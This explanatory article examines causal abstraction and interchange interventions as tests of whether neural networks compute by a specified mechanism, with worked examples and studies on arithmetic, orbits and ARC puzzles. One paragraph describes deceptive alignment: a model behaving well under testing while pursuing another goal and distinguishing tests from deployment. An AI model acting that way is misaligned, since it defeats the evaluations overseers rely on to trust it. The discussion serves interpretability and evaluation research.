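# Whether learned models must match a specified causal structure, not only produce correct outputs

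## What does it mean for a network to match a causal model?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are correct. Ordinary training doesn't directly constrain the steps between input and output, so two networks can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description is true of a more complicated system. Philosophers and computer scientists developed it with examples such as elections and the climate. From about 2020, Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues at Stanford University adapted it to study networks by experiment. They argue that where safety or fairness is at stake, a network should both produce correct outputs and have internal causes and effects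 that match a causal model specified in advance.

That claim is hard to assess until "match" has a definition.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. For example, one causal model adds three inputs, $x$, $y$ and $z$, by computing an intermediate sum $S_1 = x + y$ and then the output $S_1 + z$. On the input [1, 3, 5], $S_1$ is 4 and the output is 9.

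This program is a causal model because it also determines what happens when someone sets a variable directly. The intervention $S_1 \leftarrow 9$ replaces the rule for $S_1$ with the constant 9 and leaves every other rule unchanged. With $z = 5$, the output becomes 14, whatever the values of $x$ and $y$. A model that computes $x + y + z$ in a single step matches this program's output on every input, but it has no $S_1$ to set, so it does not determine what this intervention would do.

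A trained network is a causal model too. Its variables are its activations, the numbers its units take on between input and output. Each unit's rule is typically a weighted sum of the incoming activations followed by a fixed function. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same notation for networks and symbolic programs, as does recent work such as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). A researcher can read any activation, overwrite it with any value and let the rest of the network run as usual, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

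This causal model is far too detailed to be of much use. As a post from the Stanford AI Lab explains, someone can walk through all of a network's arithmetic and still not know whether it treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Researchers are therefore interested in small causal models that can stand in for the large one. A small model that the network is required to match is called a specification.

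### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers without error, and someone suspects that it computes $x + y$ first and then adds $z$, as the specification does. To test this, they need to say which part of the network is supposed to correspond to $S_1$. A mapping, which papers usually call an alignment, pairs each variable in the specification with a part of the network, such as $S_1$ with a hidden unit $L$. In the full definition, given in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a mapping sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable in the specification, plus a leftover group that it ignores. It also fixes which activations of a group count as which value of the corresponding variable.

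The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. It uses two inputs, a base and a source, and the Stanford AI Lab's example runs like this:

1. Run the specification on the source, [4, 5, 6]. The output is 15, and $S_1$ is 9 along the way.
2. Run the specification on the base, [1, 3, 5], but with $S_1$ forced to 9. The output changes from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activation at $L$.
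4. Run the network on the base, overwrite $L$ with the recorded activation, and let everything downstream run as usual.

The network now has to output 14. If it does, that is one piece of evidence that $L$ plays the role of $S_1$. An output of 9 means that the swap at $L$ had no effect, and an output of 15 suggests that the swap transferred the source's $z$ as well as $x + y$.

A researcher who takes the new value from another run doesn't need to know in advance how the network encodes the number 9, because that run supplies the encoding.

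One success could be luck, so the test has to cover many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of base–source pairs on which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X}\mathbb{1}\big[\,H_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

$X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. $H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the specification's output on the base when the variable $V$ takes the value it has on the source. $N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base when the part mapped to $V$ takes the value it has on the source, translated into the specification's terms if necessary (for a classifier, by taking the class with the highest score). The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If each input consists of three single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million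 ordered pairs for $S_1$ alone. For inputs such as sentences, researchers can only sample pairs. When the base and source are the same, the swap changes nothing, so the comparison only checks whether the network's ordinary output matches the specification's. Geiger and colleagues point out that behavioural accuracy is therefore a special case of IIA.

A network can score perfectly on the ordinary check and still fail some of the swaps. The 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues has an example small enough to verify by hand. The task is logical AND: output true only if both inputs are true. Coding true as 1 and false as 0, the network has two hidden units:

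$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. The sum is 1.05 on (true, true) and at most 0.55 on every other input, so all four outputs are correct. The specification stores the first input in one internal variable and the second in another, and the mapping pairs these variables with $h_1$ and $h_2$, respectively.

In another swap, the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and $h_1$ is copied from the source. Under the specification, both stored values are now true, so the output should be true. The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". Each hidden unit also depends slightly on the other input, and without that contribution the sum is too low. Across both variables, the network gets 6 of the 32 possible swaps wrong, for an IIA of 81.25%.

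The swap put this toy network in a state that none of its four inputs produces, so the failure could never occur in use. It is harder to say whether such failures help predict how a network will behave on untested inputs, and much of the dispute about mechanisms depends on the answer.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

The specification is a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on the two always have matching effects. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the condition is

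$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that the mapping covers. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the specification's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions in the same way. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the specification. Both routes have to end in the same place.

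Whether a network matches a causal model depends on which interventions the mapping covers. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed that under an earlier, looser definition, two unrelated models can each count as an abstraction of the other when there are few enough permitted interventions and background situations. They tightened the definition in stages. In the strictest version, constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. The translation of states also fixes the translation of interventions, so nobody can choose how interventions translate to get the result they want.

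The running example is an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each vote, and the simple one replaces these with vote totals for three groups of 33. Switching an advertisement on makes sense in both models. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes makes sense only in the detailed one, since the group's total also depends on 32 other people. So the match covers interventions on whole groups but not on single voters.

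Constructive abstraction is the version researchers mostly use for networks, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic one. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues argued that it suits networks because it works with sets of neurons and allows the specification to have far fewer connections than the network, in which nearly everything may feed into nearly everything else.

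For a specification with one internal variable, the exact relation holds when IIA is 1 over all pairs of inputs. With several internal variables, the network must also match the specification under swaps that set more than one variable at a time, each from its own source. The number of tests grows quickly. In a task from the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues, with two internal variables and only 81 possible inputs, testing the swaps that set both variables at once takes 81³, or 531,441, interventions.

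The result also depends on how the causal model's variables are mapped to parts of the network. If the swaps fail at $L$, the network may still represent $S_1$ somewhere else, possibly as a direction in activation space spread over many units, so researchers now often learn the mapping from data.

Large trained networks rarely pass exactly, and there is more than one way to measure how close they come. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the worst case. The specification is an approximate abstraction to within $\alpha$ if the distance between the results of the two routes is at most $\alpha$ for every permitted intervention in every situation. At $\alpha = 0$ the match is exact. IIA is an average instead. For example, the AND network passes 81.25% of swaps, but if agreement counts as distance 0 and disagreement as distance 1, its worst-case distance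 is 1, the maximum. A network with a high IIA can therefore still fail completely on a few swaps, and those may be the ones that matter for a safety argument.

Beckers and colleagues let the user choose the distance, because different people care about different errors. The 2025 framework from Geiger and colleagues also lets the user choose a measure of similarity, a weighting over interventions and a statistic to summarise the results. A user might require a perfect match on some safety-critical range of inputs but tolerate errors elsewhere.

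Another option is to look for a set of inputs on which the match is exact. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues did this with BERT, a Google language model that they trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The specification says that the model should work out how the object nouns of the two sentences, with any adjectives, relate (for instance, "book" and "chair") and use that relation to reach its verdict. BERT got 88% of test items right. In a sample of 1,000 examples, the researchers found 383 among which every swap came out as the specification predicts. They counted only examples that BERT labels correctly, so many of its right answers fall outside the set that this specification accounts for.

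### Why reading a value out is not enough

An easier way to look for $S_1$ is to fit a linear probe, a simple model that predicts $x + y$ from the network's activations, recorded on many inputs. If the probe succeeds, the value can be decoded from the activations, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

Geiger and colleagues (2021) describe a network that adds three numbers, with weights they chose by hand. Its three hidden units compute $x + y$, $x + y + z$ and $z$, and its output weights are (0, 1, 0), so the output equals the middle unit's value and every sum is correct. A probe on the first unit recovers $x + y$ perfectly, but that unit has no effect on the output.

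In the running example, the hidden units hold 4, 9 and 5 on the base input [1, 3, 5]. Replacing the first unit's value with 9, its value on the source input, leaves the output at 9, but the specification requires 14. With single-digit inputs, the network and the specification agree under this intervention only when $x + y$ is the same in both runs, which is true of 6.7% of pairs.

Changing only the output weights, to (1, 0, 1), makes the output the sum of the first and last units, so the network still adds correctly on every input. The same swap now gives 9 + 5 = 14, and IIA for $S_1$ is 100%. A single intervention can distinguish the two networks, but no behavioural test or probe of the hidden layer can, because their outputs and hidden activations are identical on every input.

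Trained networks show the same gap, though less starkly. In BERT, probes recovered the relation between the noun phrases from nearly every location that Geiger and colleagues examined, but swaps showed that it affected the verdict at only a few. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that reads true or false from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, another Google language model. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few simpler features, and then switched off different sets of features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

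A weak probe result isn't conclusive either. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer activations changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. According to the study, a changed output shows that the swapped part matters, but not whether it holds the count or passes along a signal that a later part of the network turns into one. An interchange intervention that tests a network against a specification is stricter, because it must produce a particular new output, not just any change.

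### What a specification can describe

The discussion so far has taken the specification as given. The Stanford AI Lab describes it as a partial account of how the task domain "works (or should work)", which leaves unclear what the network should match. People who want a network to have the right mechanism may want it to match the causal structure of the world, an algorithm for the task, or a rule about which influences are allowed.

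A specification of the world describes cause and effect outside the network. Geiger and colleagues have this kind in mind when they propose building in anything from common sense to advanced scientific knowledge. For a network that predicts loan defaults, the specification might be that losing a job lowers income and that low income makes default more likely. Such a specification can be false, in which case matching it perfectly does not count in the network's favor. Overwriting the activation that represents income also doesn't change anyone's actual income, so a successful swap shows only that the network's internal representation of the world agrees with the specification.

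*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an algorithm for a task as a deterministic causal model whose output, when nobody intervenes, is the correct answer. The addition specification is an algorithm in this sense. It isn't true or false of anything outside the network, and other algorithms are equally correct. For example, a network could compute $y + z$ first and then add $x$. That network would fail the test for $S_1$ even though it adds correctly. Anyone who requires a particular algorithm therefore needs a further reason, such as better performance on new inputs.

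A rule about allowed influences, such as "the applicant's ethnicity must not affect the decision," forbids certain causal paths and leaves most of the computation open. Evidence that a network follows such a rule is harder to gather because the intervention must change nothing, and a swap that has no effect at one place in the network shows only that the influence doesn't run through that place. The rule can also conflict with a faithful model of the world. If discrimination by employers lowers some applicants' incomes, then ethnicity affects the risk of default through income, and a network that matched the world exactly would contain a path that the rule may forbid.

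## Why ask for more than correct outputs?

Most AI evaluations measure only outputs. Researchers score a classifier by the share of held-out examples it labels correctly, and a language model by the probability it gives to text outside its training data. In the Stanford AI Lab post on causal abstraction, the researchers accept that such scores are informative. But they worry that in deployment, a model meets inputs unlike those in the test and may behave unsystematically, or with a bias that the test didn't detect.

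Their argument is about networks like the AND example from the 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues, which have perfect behavioural accuracy but an IIA below 100%. Such a network's solution is good but unsystematic relative to the specification. They write that "if it is vital that we conform to the causal model" for reasons of safety or fairness, then there is a pressing problem that ordinary testing did not reveal.

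This claim is conditional. The researchers don't argue that every network should match a causal model, and they don't say when a match is vital. Someone building a photo-tagging app could accept the whole argument and change nothing. Spelled out, the case for requiring a match has four premises:

1. Correct outputs on a test leave open how the network computes them.
2. Networks that compute in different ways can give different outputs on inputs outside the test.
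3. Whether a network is safe or fair depends on its outputs on those inputs, or on the way it computes.
4. Interventions can show whether a network computes in the specified way.

These premises are not equally well supported.

### Logical AND in full

The AND network shows that correct outputs do not determine the mechanism. The table lists the six swaps on which the network disagrees with the specification, with T for true and F for false. The network outputs "true" when the score, $h_1 + h_2 - 1$, is above zero. The specification requires "true" in all six cases.

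| Unit copied from the source | Base | Source | Score | Score after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (T, T) | (T, F) | 0 | 0.18 |
| $h_1$ | (F, T) | (T, T) | 0 | 0.18 |
| $h_1$ | (F, T) | (T, F) | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| $h_2$ | (T, T) | (F, T) | 0 | 0.18 |
| $h_2$ | (T, F) | (T, T) | 0 | 0.18 |
| $h_2$ | (T, F) | (F, T) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

The IIA of 81.25% depends on how ties are counted. In four of the six failed swaps, the score falls exactly on the threshold, so if a tie counted as "true", the network would fail only two swaps and its IIA would be 93.75%. But a network that always output "false" would have an IIA of 75%, because the specification's answer is "false" in 24 of the 32 swaps. Of the eight swaps that call for "true", the AND network gets two right, and in both of them the base and source are (T, T), so the swap changes nothing.

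Geiger and colleagues then apply one step of interchange intervention training (IIT), which adjusts the weights so that the network's output under a swap moves towards the one the specification predicts. The new network is

$$h_1 = 0.5012x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5512x_2,$$

and it outputs "true" when $1.0231h_1 + 1.0256h_2 - 0.9488$ is above zero. No number has moved by more than 0.0512. The four ordinary outputs are the same as before, but all 32 swaps now agree with the specification, for an IIA of 100%.

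The two weights of 0.05 haven't changed, so each hidden unit still depends slightly on the other input. Before the training step, the network needed that small contribution to exceed the threshold on (T, T), and now it doesn't. A perfect IIA therefore shows that the output responds to swaps as the specification predicts, but not that each unit stores only one input.

The original mismatch could never cause a wrong output, so the old network is as good as the new one for anyone who just wants to compute AND. The example proves that correct outputs don't determine the mechanism, even when the test covers every input. It can't show that different mechanisms give different outputs on untested inputs, because there are no untested inputs.

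The researchers also chose the weights in this example. But they found the same gap in a trained network. After training on extra examples labelled by the specification, BERT judged the relation between test sentences perfectly and still had a very low IIA.

### From the mechanism to untested inputs

Most tasks have far more possible inputs than anyone can test. Suppose two programs classify numbers as even or odd. One stores the right answers for the 1,000 test numbers and calls every other number odd, and the other checks the last digit. Both score 100% on the test, but the first is wrong about every even number outside its table. Someone who has read its code knows this without trying any of those numbers.

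A better output test would also tell these programs apart, since it needs only one new even number. *Position* (2026) argues for behavioural tests that distinguish between strategies with similar scores, and treats work on internal mechanisms as a complement. Such tests work best when the tester has some idea of which inputs to try, and a hypothesis about the mechanism can suggest them.

Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper on computational explanation gives two reasons why this matters in practice: people observe only a small sample of what a complex system does, and a "task" is usually open-ended and vaguely defined. The paper illustrates the point with a child who must say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The child succeeds when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces.

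One hypothesis is that the child compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. If so, the child should also succeed with up and down arrows, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the original test didn't measure the general ability.

But the same paper acknowledges that a prediction like this holds only if the system handles new inputs with the same mechanism, and that a variable researchers locate using a narrow set of inputs may exist only for those inputs. IIA is also an average over chosen inputs, so measuring it doesn't remove the problem of generalising from a sample, but it does test a specific hypothesis with predictions beyond that sample.

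Cognitive scientists have long linked general abilities to internal structure. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. No native English speaker can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might well be able to, because any part of it can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by arguing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts and that mental processes operate on those parts.

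Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same point about inference. People who can infer $P$ from "$P$ and $Q$ and $R$" can also infer it from "$P$ and $Q$". In the networks they had in mind, each of these premises is a separate node with no internal parts, so a designer can wire in one inference and leave out the other. The architecture allows a mind that handles premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six. Success on three-part premises is evidence about two-part premises only if the same process handles both.

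Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a network of this kind, except perhaps at the level of its hardware. That conclusion doesn't tell us much about trained networks, because a network whose architecture doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour may still learn it. By 1994, several researchers had offered network models as counterexamples, although *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

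The evidence is better now. Geiger and colleagues report that networks can learn the task with the two pairs by standard training and generalise as required. They also report that the two-step algorithm is a causal abstraction of such a network, provided the mapping uses directions in activation space instead of individual units. So training can produce systematic structure, but someone has to check whether it has done so in a particular network.

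Deception is the hardest case for output tests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard safety measures, such as red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful outputs), are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. If it can tell tests from real use, good behaviour on a million tests may be weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. Barez and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether current methods for looking inside models are adequate for such failures.

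### When the mechanism matters for its own sake

Sometimes people object to how a model reaches a decision, whatever it outputs elsewhere. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions regulations that forbid the use of protected characteristics in certain decisions. It also discusses a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar forces a choice, and the model picks the masculine "el doctor". The translation is valid, but the output alone doesn't reveal whether it reflects a linguistic convention of using the masculine by default or training data in which doctors were usually men.

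In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that mechanisms can matter even when behaviour is identical. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, and Block imagines programmers listing every one in which one party's replies are sensible. When a person types a sentence, a simple machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

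The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Even if the games are brilliant, they are no evidence that the person relaying the moves is brilliant.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

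Even if Block is right, his argument shows only that mechanisms matter to intelligence, which he takes to depend partly on how behaviour comes about. Someone who just wants harmless replies has no reason to prefer a person to a lookup machine that gives the same replies in every possible conversation. So the argument extends to rules about how a decision is made, such as a ban on using ethnicity, but not to a safety requirement that concerns only what the system does. Under such a requirement, a mismatch with the specified causal structure matters only if it makes harmful outputs more likely on some input the system will receive.

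Even when a mechanism matters for its own sake, researchers have to identify it. Lee and colleagues extend the translation example with toy training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that causes the model to choose the masculine form. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might represent "male", in which case it doesn't. Every training example fits both readings, so researchers can tell which is correct only by testing inputs that separate the two, such as a sentence about a man with another job.

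Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they think many current claims fall short. Whether interventions can reveal the mechanism depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the method.

### How much of the specification has to match?

"The network must match the causal model" can mean several things, and some of them demand much more than others.

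The weakest version of the requirement only forbids an influence, such as an applicant's ethnicity affecting a lender's decision. Block's position on intelligence has this form, since it excludes lookup tables without requiring any particular alternative. He imagines Martians who behave like humans but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent.

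Researchers can look for a forbidden influence by erasing a concept from the network's activations and checking whether the outputs change. The Stanford AI Lab post treats this as a case of causal abstraction whose specification is a chain of only three variables.

A more demanding version, which Geiger and colleagues used in their 2022 tests, requires one particular intermediate variable. They start from a specification with many variables, keep only the inputs, the output and one internal variable, and rewrite the remaining rules to incorporate everything else. In their specification for comparing two sentences, the internal variable they keep is the relation between the verb phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". A network passes if it computes that relation by any method and uses it correctly.

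The strongest version requires the network to implement the whole specified algorithm, with a counterpart for every variable. This excludes networks that are correct and perfectly systematic but follow a different procedure, like the earlier example that adds $y + z$ first. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument doesn't justify excluding them, because at most it supports requiring some general procedure, without favoring any particular one.

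Failing the strongest version is also weak evidence of failing the weakest. Suppose the AND network had a third input, the applicant's ethnicity, with zero weight into both hidden units. Ethnicity could never affect the output, so the network would comply with the lender's rule. Its IIA for the AND specification would still be 81.25%, and an auditor who took that number as a sign of discrimination would be wrong.

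## Do models reach right answers by the wrong mechanism?

Researchers can test whether trained models often behave like the AND network, reaching right answers by an unintended mechanism. They can intervene inside a network, infer its mechanism from its mistakes on new inputs, or ask a model how it got its answer. Interventions give the most direct evidence. Mistakes are easier to collect, but a model can make them while using the right mechanism. A model's own explanation is the easiest to get, but it may not describe what the model computed.

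### Equal scores, different behaviour

Engineers often treat two models with the same test score as interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested this assumption in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), using production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained each system repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which determines things like a network's initial weights.

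The resulting models did equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The researchers then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that an ordinary test score doesn't. Some compare accuracy across subgroups, such as people with different skin types. Others use data from a different source, such as another instrument, or edit an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. In every application, models with near-identical held-out scores behaved differently on these tests.

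The models failed differently from one another, so the training data and test score did not determine which mechanism each model learned, and something as arbitrary as the random seed did. If the data had simply favoured a bad shortcut, every model should have learned it and failed in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models with similar held-out performance. They also suggest that making a model behave well under stress need not reduce its ordinary accuracy. All of this evidence comes from outputs, so it shows that the models don't all compute the same function but doesn't show what any of them computes.

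Sometimes a shortcut does improve accuracy on the dataset. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues, in which a network that diagnoses skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous. They may have used information that isn't in the image, so the most accurate possible network for this dataset has to use the ink. In real use, the network would help make the diagnosis before anyone had drawn the ink. Training with a new seed or more images from the same clinics wouldn't fix this. Here too, the finding concerns which part of the input the diagnosis depended on, not the computation inside the network.

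Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, looked for alternative mechanisms on purpose. They trained several models together on the same data and penalised each pair for reacting to the same changes in the input $x$. For models $f_1$ and $f_2$, the penalty was

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f$ is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's output fastest, and the penalty is zero when the two models' gradients are at right angles. A second penalty kept the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary. Without it, the models could satisfy the first penalty by differing only in how they respond to meaningless pixel noise.

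In one task, models answered questions about photographs, such as whether the man to the right of a hammer is wearing glasses. Teney and colleagues obtained three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data. Heat maps of the image regions that mattered to each model suggested that all three relied on different visual cues. The researchers computed these maps from the networks' internals but did not intervene on those internals. Because the penalty forced the models to differ, the experiment shows that several mechanisms can fit the data, but not that ordinary training would find all of them.

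### Arithmetic from many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give much more direct evidence in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They asked whether language models do sums with a general algorithm, like the column addition children learn, or recall answers from their training data. They studied two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

The researchers ran each model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", swapped in activations from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They didn't use a specification to predict the new output, because they wanted to find out which parts of the network matter. By repeating the swap across the network, they found a small set of parts that had most of the effect on the answer. When they fixed everything else at its average activation, Llama 3 8B kept 96% of its performance,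 measured by the score it gives the correct answer. In the later layers, which produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. That isn't enough to solve 226 − 68, but if another neuron raises the scores of answers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from both. A few more rules of this kind can single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they found that it explains most of the model's correct answers, even early in training. So the models neither follow one algorithm nor look up each answer.

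The interventions are good evidence that these neurons produce the right answers, but the descriptions of what each neuron does are a bit less exact. The researchers defined the patterns by looking at plots of activations. They then used an automated procedure that matched a neuron to a pattern if the overlap between the prompts that activate the neuron and those that fit the pattern met a threshold of 0.6. This procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

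Whether this mechanism counts as wrong depends on the specification. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but a rule about results between 150 and 180 applies only within that range. The researchers tested prompts whose numbers and answers each fit in a single token (one unit of text for the model), which for Llama 3 8B means numbers up to 1,000. The models had to answer in one step, and the researchers analysed only the sums they got right. A current model can write out its working or run a program, so heuristics like these needn't limit its final answer.

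### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

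They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, with the task of predicting the planets' next positions. On solar systems that it hadn't seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that predicts orbits by working with masses and distances should find this force easy to learn. The researchers trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining 99% were poor.

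They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions in each of five samples. The search produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which ignores distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task was feasible.

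Vafa and colleagues inferred all this from behaviour after extra training. They didn't look for forces inside the original network. A network could compute something like a force when it predicts orbits and still fail to reuse it when trained on a new task.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn just enough about the position for the task they were trained on. Networks that had learned to predict moves proposed a legal move about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers then trained them to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Across several types of network, those that generalised more in line with the true board were also better at learning new tasks, such as predicting which player has more pieces.

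In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit failure to the data format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins are next to each other. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the codes had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. A network can't compute accurate distances or forces without accurate positions.

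Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise to its inputs during training, so that it would learn to recover from its own small errors. Predictions improved, but Newton's law still didn't appear. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use:

| Past positions available | $R^2$ of a probe for the force | $R^2$ of a probe for the ellipse |
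|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a short enough time step, Newton's law needs only the current and previous positions to determine the next one. A network that sees just those two almost has to compute something like a force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Since the evidence comes only from probes, "Newton" and "Kepler" are plausible interpretations of the results rather than established mechanisms. But the experiment shows that a small change in the set-up can greatly change what a network represents.

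### Right grids from unintended rules

For large reasoning models, much of the evidence comes from puzzles. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

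Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids as digits standing for colours and had to return both the output grid and the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit the examples at all. They did the same for rules that people had written in an earlier study. The last four columns below break down only the correct grids.

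| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 slightly outscored people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rule that finds the least frequent digits, sorts them and returns the second smallest. The rule fits the examples and gives the right answer, but only by coincidence, because the digits are arbitrary labels for colours.

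This evidence relies on the models' own accounts of their rules. A model's rule matched its grid in over 90% of cases, but that doesn't prove the model used the rule to produce the grid. The accounts also vary between runs. When each model attempted 48 test grids three times, its rule fell in the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The comparison with people is limited too, because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify, and people saw pictures instead of digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits.

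Replacing the digits can test for such shortcuts without relying on explanations. In a preliminary experiment on ARC, the researchers swapped each digit for a symbol, such as "!" for 0, which leaves every puzzle logically unchanged. Over two runs, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 79% to 65%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 23% to 15%. The unfamiliar format might explain some of the drop, but a solver that used only shapes and colours should have lost very little accuracy.

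Scores can also make a model look worse than it is. When the puzzles were presented as images, o3 produced the right grid for 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%. In many cases it had apparently found the rule but misread or misdrew the grid.

### Have these failures shrunk?

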